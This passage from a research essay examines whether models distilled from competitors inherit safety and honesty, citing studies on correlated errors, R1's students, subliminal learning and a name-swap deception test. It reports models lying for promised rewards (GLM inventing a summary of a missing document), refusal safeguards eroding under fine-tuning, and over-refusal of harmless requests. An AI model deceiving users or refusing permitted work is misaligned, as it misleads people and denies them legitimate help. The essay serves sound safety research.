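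Some of the effect survived, since pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 between 1.9 and 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas. But the original figure came from pairs of answers by the same model, so it measures how much each model repeats itself more than how alike different developers' models are. The current version of the Hivemind paper acknowledges that random pairs are not a matched baseline.

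Cosine similarity is also a poor way to look for common ancestry, because it depends mostly on a text's topic and barely on which model wrote it. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to different prompts, the average similarity was 0.111 for pairs from the same model and 0.109 for pairs from different models.

### Comparing mistakes

Two good models agree on most factual questions because both answer correctly. Their mistakes are better evidence of common ancestry, since a question usually has several wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong.

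On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both answered a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. These chance rates are too low, because question writers often make some wrong options more tempting than others. If the answer key is wrong, good models will also share an "error" that is really the correct answer.

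Kim and colleagues then tested which features of a pair of models predicted shared errors. On the smaller leaderboard, coming from the same company raised the pair's agreement on errors by 2.2 percentage points, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average raised it by about 13.5 points. On the larger leaderboard, which lists only open models, coming from the same company raised agreement by 6.6 points and having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6, while the same difference in accuracy raised it by only about 5. So both ancestry and ability make errors more alike, and their relative importance depends on which models researchers compare.

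One pair of models is hard to explain without a common origin. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 3,100 questions, or 22% of the smaller leaderboard. They chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of these, so they differed on only about four. By comparison, two Llama models, one of which Meta built from the other's line, matched on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the Google and Writer models. General ability can't explain such a close match, but one model may derive from the other, or the leaderboard may have recorded the same model twice.

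Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that corrects for accuracy, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It starts with the agreement that would occur if each model picked an answer at random according to its own probabilities:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{i} p_1(o_i)\,p_2(o_i)$$

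Here $D$ is the set of questions and $p_1(o_i)$ is the probability that the first model gives to option $o_i$. The agreement expected from two unrelated models is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

where $\bar p_1$ is the average probability that the first model gives to the correct option and $|O(x)|$ is the number of options. The final score is the share of the possible extra agreement that the models actually show:

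$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The same raw agreement suggests common ancestry much more strongly between weak models than between strong ones. Suppose two models agree on 90% of four-option questions. If each is right 90% of the time, unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree on about 81%, so the score is 0.46. If each is right half the time, unrelated models would agree on about 33%, so the score is 0.85.

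Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. The researchers compared only models from different developers, to prevent distillation from distorting the result. This rules out the effect of companies distilling their own models, but companies training on competitors' models could still account for part of the trend.

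These shared mistakes also affect how far we can trust AI judges. In one test, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. All nine judges tested favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. If the same holds for judgements of conduct, a lab that uses one model to check another could miss faults that both models have.

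### Convergence without copying

Models can also become alike because they learn about the same world. A model that predicts text about chemistry well has to represent facts about chemistry, and those facts are the same for every developer. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) argues more broadly that as networks improve, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. Goel and colleagues cite this work as a reason to ask whether models' mistakes converge too.

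One difficulty for this explanation is that models that agree more as they improve may also share more training data. It also explains shared knowledge better than shared mistakes, because facts about the world don't make one wrong answer more likely than another. The stronger trend in instruction-tuned models suggests that something in post-training adds to the similarity. Facts about the world also don't settle how an assistant should behave, so if models converge on decent conduct without copying, the more likely cause is the norms in the human writing they are trained on.

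Models can give similar answers because they learned from human writing. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. There is no good evidence that these companies train on each other's outputs, and people have used the metaphor since antiquity. In the older set of 43 open models, many of whose developers had more reason to train on a competitor's outputs, the figure was 90.2%. Copying could explain the difference, but so could the slightly different prompt or the age of the models.

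To tell whether models are more uniform than their human sources, researchers need people's answers to the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some but suspected that chatbots had written most of the submissions. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that made this comparison on creative tasks and found that models' answers resembled each other much more than people's did. So human writing probably doesn't explain all the similarity. The rest could come from training on other models' outputs or from developers using similar training methods.

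Shared arbitrary details are better evidence of common descent than shared behavior we would expect from any model. Scholars who trace which medieval manuscripts were copied from which rely mainly on shared errors, since two scribes can preserve the correct text independently but are unlikely to make the same strange mistake. Similarly, if two models both say that Paris is the capital of France, or both decline to help build a bomb, we learn almost nothing about their ancestry, because unrelated models would probably do the same.

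A shared wrong answer is a little more informative. If closely related models pick the same wrong option 97% of the time, as the two Llama models do, and an average pair does so 60% of the time, one shared error is only about 1.6 times as likely for related models. A peculiar phrase could be much stronger evidence. To use invented rates, if a student used the phrase in one answer out of ten and an unrelated model used it in one out of a thousand, the student would be 100 times as likely to produce it. The phrase also has to be rare in human writing. "Elevate your iPhone with our" sounds like ordinary advertising copy, so two models could easily have learned it from human advertisements.

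Even a convincing match doesn't show who copied whom, because $S$, $\mu$ and CAPA stay the same when the two models are swapped. A high score could also mean that both developers bought the same dataset from a third company. Release dates and training records can sometimes establish the direction of copying.

### Similarity in safety behaviour

These studies compare models on mathematics, programming, exam questions, job applications and everyday requests. None applies its measure to safety behaviour, such as which harmful requests two models answer, which harmless ones they refuse, or how they deceive users. The automated audits and the survey of stated preferences described earlier do compare the behaviour of different developers' models, but they measure how well each model does rather than whether the models fail in the same cases.

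The closest evidence comes from the jailbreak tests in which Qwen-Max called itself Claude. Lee and colleagues noticed that it often first refused to play the requested role, in words much like Claude's, and concluded that it had "significantly absorbed Claude's safety alignment mechanisms". That conclusion is too strong, because they didn't test whether Qwen-Max refuses the same requests as Claude. The wording suggests only that the model learned some of Claude's refusals or text that quoted them.

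Researchers could test this by adapting the work on mistakes. They could collect harmless requests that at least one model refuses and harmful ones that at least one model answers, then check whether two developers' models fail on the same requests more often than their overall failure rates predict. Goel and colleagues similarly suggest using their measure to check whether different safety methods have independent benefits. They mention a study that found that "unlearning", a technique for removing dangerous knowledge, works much like training a model to refuse, although its inventors had proposed it as a separate safeguard.

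Such a test would have to account for developers borrowing rules, since two models may both refuse to give a drug dose because they follow similar policies. It would be stronger evidence of common ancestry if both refused the same harmless question about gardening, which no policy forbids, and gave the same mistaken reason.

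## Which behaviour passes from teacher to student

Distillation weakens the evidence that many developers have independently aligned their models only if students learn good behaviour from their teachers along with skills. A model that learned programming from Claude's transcripts may also have learned honesty from them, or its developer may have had to teach it honesty separately. Experiments with known teachers suggest that whether good behaviour passes to the student depends on what the teacher's text covers and what further training the student gets.

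### Imitating ChatGPT

After Alpaca and Vicuna, many people thought that a small team could nearly match ChatGPT by training a model on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, collected from a site for sharing conversations, a research dataset and public chat servers. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which.

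The crowdworkers rated around 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with correct answers, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20% before this training and 15% after it, while ChatGPT scored 31%. More imitation data didn't improve the students' programming or mathematics, but starting from a larger base model did.

The students mainly learned ChatGPT's style. Before training, LLaMA wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT had written one. After training, it did so in 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of its answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The students also wrote less toxic text than LLaMA when they continued passages chosen to provoke it, and Gudibande and colleagues concluded that students inherit their teacher's safety guidelines. The experiment supports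 a narrower conclusion, because LLaMA had no safety training, so many kinds of polite text might have made it less toxic, and a toxicity score doesn't measure whether a student refuses the same dangerous requests as ChatGPT.

Narrower data did pass on some ability. When the same 13-billion-parameter model learned from 6,000 examples that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose from 20% to 27%. Newer teachers that show their working have a much larger effect. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small Llama model on solutions by GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The model's score on school mathematics problems rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, but only to 3% when it trained on just questions and final answers. On a harder set of problems, the best result was 16%, compared with 11% for final answers alone.

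Doubts about whether students can copy a teacher's capabilities are partly out of date, but students still improve mostly at what their training data covers. If the same is true of behaviour, a student trained on coding transcripts has little opportunity to learn when to refuse.

### The students of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released six smaller models with R1, which it had made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. They are useful for this question because their teacher is known. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, gave five of them four sets of harmful requests and had a classifier from Meta judge whether each answer was safe. They compared these students with the assistants that Alibaba and Meta had made from the same model lines, then gave the students a small amount of safety training. The figures are average percentages of safe answers:

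| Student's starting line | Alibaba's or Meta's own assistant | R1's student | R1's student after safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 81.6 | 35.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 80.7 | 45.4 | 93.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 85.0 | 55.7 | 94.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 86.5 | 64.5 | 95.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 88.0 | 68.4 | 96.1 |

R1's students scored 15 to 29 points higher than the other assistants on reasoning tests but ended up much less safe. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise found a distilled R1 model less safe than the safety-trained model it was compared with.

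DeepSeek started most of these students from base models, which had no safety training for distillation to destroy. For those students, the table's first two columns compare two models trained from the same base, rather than one model before and after distillation. The comparison shows that R1's examples taught less safe behaviour than Alibaba's and Meta's own post-training did. R1's training had included a stage that rewarded harmless answers, but DeepSeek documents no such stage for the students.

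R1 may also have been a poor model to learn safety from, since a student is unlikely to learn refusals that its teacher seldom gives. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by researchers from a Cisco subsidiary and the University of Pennsylvania in which R1 complied with all 50 harmful prompts.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues at China Unicom got more mixed results when they tested all six students in Chinese. On average, the students refused 59% of risky questions, compared with 61% for the corresponding assistants from Alibaba and Meta, and gave harmful answers to 3.1%, compared with 5.6%. All six were worse than those assistants at recognising discriminatory content. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student is the most informative case, because DeepSeek did start it from a finished assistant. Its refusal rate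 rose from 52% to 55% and its rate of harmful answers fell from 6.9% to 3.5%. Both changes brought it closer to R1, which refused 68% of the questions on this test and gave no harmful answers, according to *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025). However, the student became worse at identifying risky content in multiple-choice questions.

These results fit together if R1 was fairly careful with the Chinese questions but easy to exploit with the English ones, and its students learned some of each behaviour. The method of distillation also matters. *aiXamine* (2026) compared two models distilled from Qwen 2.5 14B. One, from the developer Cogito, resisted adversarial inputs better than the original, while R1's student did far worse.

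Even a student that refuses may have learned only the form of its teacher's caution. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that whether R1's 8-billion-parameter Llama student refused depended largely on the opening sentence of its reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the decision by contrast developed gradually over the whole chain of thought. The paper suggests that imitation may produce reasoning that looks like deliberation but doesn't fully function as deliberation.

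### Copying safety on purpose

The last column of the table shows that a student can also learn safety by imitation, even from R1. Wang and colleagues collected about 41,000 harmful instructions and wrote safety rules for eight categories, drawing on the published policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They gave R1 each instruction with the relevant rules and recorded its reasoning and answer. GPT-4o scored the results, and the researchers kept 1,000 of the best. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on these took 45 minutes on eight processors. The student then gave safe answers more often than Meta's assistant, and its reasoning score fell by only about one point.

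The training also made the students refuse some harmless questions that sounded dangerous. In the two models tested for this, adding 915 examples of acceptable requests raised the share of these questions answered properly from 69% to 78%, but lowered the safety rate by about four percentage points.

R1 seems to have been able to apply safety rules when given them, even though it often ignored safety otherwise. A student's behaviour therefore depends on what its developer asks the teacher to produce, as well as on how the teacher normally behaves. A company that sends Claude only programming problems is not asking for the behaviour relevant to alignment.

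The teacher can also come from another company, or be the student itself. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that one of R1's students gained 25.3% in safety after training on data from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, though its reasoning got worse. *STAR-S* (2026) trained a model on its own written reasoning about safety rules. This worked about as well as, or slightly better than, training on similar reasoning by DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models. A developer with written rules and a capable model doesn't need a competitor's refusals, so similar refusals are weak evidence of copying.

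### How ordinary training weakens refusals

A developer can also start from an assistant that already refuses harmful requests and train it on a competitor's outputs. This can weaken the existing safety training even if the new data is harmless. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that training Llama models and GPT-3.5 Turbo on common, harmless datasets weakened their safety, though less than training on harmful data did.

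Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) studied distillation specifically in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. Their students were small Llama, Gemma and Qwen assistants, each taught by a larger assistant from the same family. They trained the students on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 everyday instructions with answers written by people. Half of the training objective rewarded the student for reproducing those answers, and the other half for matching the teacher's probabilities.

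Compliance with the harmful requests in HarmBench rose from 12% to 40% for Llama, from 12% to 20% for Gemma and from 18% to 31% for Qwen. On SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, Gemma's compliance rose from 16% to 51%. These models were trained with the special markers that normally separate the turns of a conversation. When Budathoki and colleagues trained the models without the markers, Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose only to 19% and Qwen's on HarmBench stayed close to 18%, but Llama's on HarmBench still reached 30%.

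The teachers probably did not cause most of this. Training Gemma on the same human-written answers, with the markers but without a teacher, raised its compliance on SORRY-Bench to 53%. For Qwen too, the damage was about the same with or without a teacher. The exception was Llama, which did worse on HarmBench with a teacher.

Training a student even on a teacher's refusals can make the student less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 prompts, in ten languages, that tried to get it to say something harmful. They fine-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Llama assistants on these answers and tested them on 3,150 other harmful prompts. The teacher answered 3.1% of the test prompts unsafely. After fine-tuning, Gemma's rate of unsafe answers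 rose from 5.0% to 21.6% and Qwen's from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama's rise from 12.5% to 13.9% was not statistically significant.

The researchers think the damage came mainly from fine-tuning on a narrow task, which made the students forget earlier training. They also suspect o1-mini's borderline answers, which discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing. An AI judge classed about a third of the answers as borderline, and removing them reduced the damage and sometimes reversed it. A small student may learn from such answers to engage with dangerous subjects without learning the judgement that kept the teacher's answers safe.

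This seems to contradict the success of *STAR-1*. The students' earlier safety training can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also improved ordinary Qwen and Llama assistants with their 1,000 examples. But they wrote explicit rules and discarded about 98% of the candidate examples, whereas Zhang, Liu and colleagues at first used everything o1-mini wrote, in languages where safety training is often weaker. A company that collects a competitor's answers in bulk and filters them for programming quality is unlikely to have selected them in the way that made *STAR-1* work.

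### Seven models told they were Claude

These experiments used small student models, and most measured only refusals. The disputed models are much larger, and the more interesting question is whether they learned some of Claude's character. When Benji Berczi and Kyuhee Kim asked Kimi K3 for its name on 17 July 2026, they also ran a wider test. They published it on 24 July, according to TechFeed.

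The researchers changed a model's name to see what else changed. If a model has learned Claude as a separate character, telling it that it is Claude should make it behave like that character. If it has picked up only the name, its behaviour should stay the same. Earlier work with the same tool, *Personascope*, showed that the name a model claims doesn't reliably indicate how it will behave. Models that had taken on the identity of Lord Voldemort in different ways all claimed to be him, but when asked a question about values, some gave an ordinary safe refusal and others gave harmful advice.

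Besides K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2, Berczi and Kim tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and three open models: Meta's Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen3 (235 billion) and Google's Gemma 3 (27 billion). They left the system prompt empty or added one line, such as "You are Claude, a large language model from Anthropic." They asked each identity question ten times. Most models accepted a new name. In 29 of the 38 combinations of model and foreign identity, the model accepted the identity at least 90% of the time.

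To test honesty, they wrote five scenarios, based on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, that promised the model a reward for lying. In one, a hiring manager asks whether the model has finished summarising a 50-page document that doesn't exist, adding that only candidates who say yes will get the job. The main comparisons used 120 trials for each model and prompt, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers. A second judge from a different company agreed with at least 94% of its verdicts.

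With no system prompt, GLM was deceptive in 63–69% of trials. In the hiring scenario, it invented a summary of the missing document. Kimi K3 was deceptive in about 1% of trials, mostly by claiming to have had a cheerful day. People suspected that both models had learned from Claude's outputs, yet their rates of deception were very different.

When Berczi and Kim told GLM that it was Claude, its rate fell to 22%. But the rate also fell to between 20% and 40% when they called it a helpful assistant, ChatGPT or GLM, so the name Claude did no better than a generic description. Even a prompt containing only the date lowered it to 43%. GLM seems to behave much better when something indicates that it is working as an assistant, and there is no sign that it needs Claude's character to do so. K3 stayed at or near zero under every prompt.

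Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 also had deception rates close to zero. Llama was deceptive in 74% of trials and Gemma in 87%, and both rates rose when the models were told they were Claude. Neither Meta, which made Llama, nor Google, which made Gemma, faces accusations of distilling Claude. Good behaviour in this test is therefore far from universal, and whether a model copied Claude doesn't neatly separate the honest models from the rest.

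K3's safety results looked like Claude's, but they looked just as much like GPT-5.2's. On personality questionnaires, K3 was statistically indistinguishable from Sonnet 4.6 on seven of eight traits, and GLM matched Sonnet almost as well despite lying so often. Phrasing was more distinctive. The table gives the percentage of each model's answers to the deception scenarios that contained a given habit:

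| Model | Opening such as "I want to be direct with you" | "Genuinely" | "I appreciate" | Em dash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 88 | 92 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 37 | 0 | 92 |
| GLM | 12 | 28 | 11 | 54 |
| GLM as Claude | 42 | 69 | 61 | 93 |
| K3 | 11 | 56 | 21 | 95 |
| K3 as Claude | 11 | 48 | 23 | 92 |

When GLM answered as Claude, it adopted some of Claude's phrases and overused others that Sonnet hardly used, as if it had learned a stereotype of Claude. K3 had no second persona, and its ordinary style wasn't much like Sonnet's. This difference in style is some evidence against the idea that K3 learned its honesty by imitating Claude's answers, because the ChatGPT experiments suggest that student models copy style most easily. It also makes it unlikely that Moonshot was secretly passing these questions to Claude.

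But Moonshot could have learned from Claude without copying its style. If it used Claude to grade K3's answers, K3 could have picked up Claude's standards and kept its own phrasing. Moonshot could also have rewritten Claude's answers, or learned from an older Claude model that wrote differently from Sonnet 4.6. K3 and GLM also aren't a fair pair for comparing the effects of distillation. Anthropic says Moonshot trained on Claude's replies to real users, which would have taught K3 more about how to treat people than Zhipu's data cleaning and grading taught GLM.

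The name had its largest effect on politically sensitive questions about China. GLM gave uncensored answers to 17% of these by default and to 85% when named Claude. Much of this increase came from where the developer was said to be, since GLM gave uncensored answers to 62–81% of the questions when its developer was described as Western and to 27% when it was described as based in Beijing. Qwen kept to the official position under every name. K3 is hard to assess because Moonshot's service blocked 40 of 48 requests before they reached the model.

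The honesty test was limited to single exchanges in scenarios that Berczi and Kim wrote by hand, with openly fictional stakes. A model that lies when a prompt practically invites it to may be treating the request as a game, which could explain why Llama and Gemma became more deceptive when given a role. The test also didn't require a model to plan or to keep up a lie. K3 wrote out its reasoning before answering and GLM by default did not, although switching on GLM's reasoning lowered its rate only slightly. The results show that K3 and GLM respond differently to an invitation to lie, but they are weak evidence of how either would act as an agent with something to gain.

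### Refusals and honesty can come apart

In its February 2026 complaint about illicit distillation, Anthropic wrote that models built this way are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks. It gave no measurements to support this prediction.

Part of the claim is true by definition, because some of Anthropic's safeguards are outside the model, such as classifiers that screen requests and staff who close suspicious accounts. A competitor can't copy these by training on Claude's text. The claim is also plausible for refusals within the model, because the campaigns that Anthropic describes targeted reasoning, tool use and coding. R1's students gained those skills without becoming nearly as safe as comparable assistants. *DART* (2026) reports a similar result on a smaller scale. Its student learned from a teacher to reason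 about when people's demographic differences matter, but it didn't pick up the restraint that kept the teacher's answers harmless and needed further training to correct this. The researchers hypothesise that distillation passes on explicit knowledge of a task more readily than implicit limits on behaviour.

Anthropic's claim is much weaker as a prediction about finished models. A thousand well-chosen examples were enough to make R1's students refuse more reliably than Alibaba's and Meta's assistants, so any developer that cares about refusals can add them after distilling. In a separate part of Berczi and Kim's study, K3 held to moral boundaries in 87–100% of trials. These trials didn't cover bioweapons or hacking, so they don't settle whether K3 has the specific protections Anthropic is worried about, but they show that a suspected student can be cautious.

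The claim also doesn't cover general honesty and cooperation, which matter more to the optimistic argument. A model could answer dangerous questions about chemistry and still be truthful with its users, or it could refuse all such questions and then lie about having finished a task. The evidence on distilled models suggests that these qualities do vary separately. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary assistants and found that the distilled models did worse in some areas and better in others. On harmless prompts, stereotyped answers rose from 4.9% to 10.5%, while toxic ones rose only from 17.7% to 20.3%. Privacy improved. After a prompt with three examples of protecting personal information, the distilled models leaked such information in 5% of cases, compared with 22% for the ordinary assistants. After three examples of leaks, the figures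 were 50% and 97%.

A single average can hide such changes. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) found that small distilled models passed overall checks for stereotyping even though they no longer tended to decline ambiguous questions about social groups. The overall score alone would have suggested that the models had improved.

Some kinds of honesty may be especially hard to copy because they depend on what the student itself knows. If a teacher answers a question confidently and correctly, a student that doesn't know the answer learns to sound confident anyway. Gudibande and colleagues warned that this trains a model to guess, and their student models did write authoritative answers full of mistakes. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, the distilled models declined only 8% of questions about events after their training data ended. But K3 could easily have learned from a teacher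 not to claim to have read a missing document, because that rule requires no special knowledge.

### If the safeguards don't carry over

If Anthropic is right that its safeguards don't survive distillation, then a distilled model that reliably refuses dangerous requests must have got its refusals elsewhere, most likely from its own developer's safety work. Its refusals would then be more independent of the teacher model than the copying suggests. Moonshot, for instance, would have had to decide what K3 should refuse, train it to do so and check that the training worked, and any of these steps could have failed.

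But that independence is limited. The developer may have used another company's model as the teacher or judge for its safety training, as Wang and colleagues did with R1 and GPT-4o, and may have based its rules on those of American companies. Success would also be evidence that a developer can reproduce a known kind of safety training, not that it can discover one.

The argument also applies only to behaviour that distillation tends to lose. If ordinary honesty passes to students through replies to users, K3's near-zero rate of deception could come from Claude even if its refusals come from Moonshot. Someone who dismisses K3's good conduct as a copy of Claude's, while also warning that distillation removes safeguards, has to say which behaviour each claim is about. The available experiments can't show which parts of K3's conduct came from Claude, because none compared the honesty of a large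 model trained on a competitor's coding transcripts with that of an otherwise identical model trained without them.

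## Traits passed through unrelated data

A student model can pick up a trait from its teacher through training text unrelated to that trait, which researchers call subliminal learning. If this worked well between different companies' models, a developer that took only programming answers from Claude might also have copied some of Claude's character, and nobody could tell by reading the data. In the original experiments, the effect is strong between models that started from the same weights and weak between others. Ordinary prose seems to transmit traits more strongly than lists of numbers do.

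### From a love of owls to a list of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published their study in *Nature* in 2026. They made a teacher by giving a model a trait through fine-tuning or a system prompt such as "You love owls". The teacher then did an unrelated task, such as continuing a list of numbers, writing code or reasoning through a problem. The researchers discarded every answer that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. This student never saw the system prompt, yet it tended to acquire the teacher's preference. The researchers reported the same result for misaligned teachers.

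Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment with 10,000 number sequences per student and added actors and politicians. In their most striking example, a small Qwen 2.5 student gave Donald Trump's name in about 78% of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher prompted to admire him, compared with 0.06% for a control student whose teacher had no such prompt. They also trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than chance.

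The effect is uneven, though. Gemma showed a weaker effect than Qwen, and Ministral, a French model of similar size, showed almost none. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's preferred animal. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and no transfer of a more complex bias such as the belief that AI is superior to humans.

Students can pick up more than simple preferences. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated two experiments by Dubiński and colleagues. In one, students got better at counting letters by training on a skilled teacher's answers to ordinary instructions. In the other, they learned from number sequences to answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. The second experiment gave the students the teacher's probabilities, which a company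 copying Claude would not have. But the teacher's text alone can be enough, since *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have seen the effect with and without the probabilities.

### Why the starting weights matter

The effect is easier to see in a much smaller network. Cloud and colleagues built one with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs. They trained a teacher to recognise digits using only the ten outputs, then trained a student with the same initial weights to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student learned to recognise digits without seeing any during training. Feng and colleagues later repeated the experiment.

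This works because training the teacher on digits also changes its spare outputs, and those changes contain information about how its weights moved. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect for very small training steps. Suppose that teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and that the teacher takes one step to reduce some loss $L$, such as its error on digits. Its weights move by $\Delta_T = -\varepsilon \nabla L(\theta_0)$. Its output on any input $x$ changes by about $J(x)\Delta_T$, where $J(x)$ describes how the original model's output on $x$ responds to small changes in each weight. If the student now takes one step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move by about

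$$\Delta_S = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[J(x)^\top J(x)\right]\Delta_T$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over the training inputs. Multiplying the two movements together gives

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert J(x)\Delta_T\rVert^2\right] \ge 0$$

An average of squares can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. The teacher's step reduced $L$, so the student's step also reduces $L$ or, to a first approximation, leaves it unchanged. This holds for any inputs, including noise and lists of numbers.

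If the student starts from different weights, it has a different $J(x)$, and the argument fails. A weight change that makes one model prefer owls might have no recognisable effect in another. Even with shared weights, the theorem covers only one small step, and it gives the direction of that step but not how much of the trait the student will acquire. It also assumes that training changed the teacher's weights, but in most of the animal experiments the teacher only had a system prompt.

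*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how a teacher prompted to have a preference passes it on. The researchers found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activity. This vector affects what the model says about cats and slightly shifts which numbers it picks. A student trained to imitate the numbers develops a similar vector, and then talks about cats. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference.

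Models from different families represent the same concept with different vectors, so the side effects on the numbers they write differ too. Blank and colleagues found that adding Olmo's own vector for a trait made Olmo worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen model with that trait had written. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) also traces the effect to accidental features of the weights. Adding the same kind of random noise to the weights of teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

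### The dispute over LoRA

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The add-on's rank limits the number of independent directions in which it can change each part of the model. In June 2026 Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends entirely on LoRA. In their tests it was strongest at intermediate ranks, weak at very low or high ones, and absent when they trained all the weights. If they were right, the effect would matter little for large developers that train all of a model's weights.

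In November, Feng and colleagues pointed out that Nief and colleagues had used a single learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, although low ranks need a larger one. When Feng's group tuned the rate separately for each rank, the trait transferred most strongly at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3%. But full fine-tuning also worked with enough data. After training on a million sequences from an owl-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student named the owl 86% of the time. Repeating a small set of examples many times didn't have the same effect.

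So subliminal learning doesn't require LoRA, and developers who train all the weights can't rule it out on that basis. Companies that collect millions of answers from a teacher are closer to the conditions in which full fine-tuning passed on the trait.

Nief and colleagues also found that the student usually shows the trait only when tested with the system prompt used in training. A Qwen student trained to like wolves named them in up to 50% of answers under its usual prompt but in only about 13% with no prompt, compared with 9% before training. Feng and colleagues always tested their students under the training prompt, so their results don't show whether more data would remove this dependence. A trait that disappears when a company changes the system prompt is unlikely to explain an assistant's general good conduct.

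### What follows for different developers

Subliminal learning depends on starting weights, so a company's exposure to it has little to do with how much the company copied. Many smaller developers build assistants from the same open base, such as a Llama or Qwen model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that some also train an open base model on answers from its maker's own assistant, which was built from the same base. The teacher and student then share their starting weights, which is the best case for subliminal learning. Two companies could both do this, remove everything about ethics or refusals from the data, and still end up with assistants that have some of the original's dispositions. Their good behaviour would be weak evidence that each company had aligned its model independently.

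Moonshot can't have started Kimi from Claude's weights, because Anthropic has never released them. The most direct test of whether traits pass between models with different starting weights comes from Feng and colleagues, who trained a Qwen and a Llama model on the same million number sequences, generated by a Qwen teacher with a strong preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. Traits can therefore pass between model families, but the effect was small even with a million examples from a teacher with such a strong preference. It would be an unlikely explanation for Kimi K3's near-zero rate of deception, or for its calling itself Claude, which the style of Claude's answers explains better.

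### Traits that do cross between families

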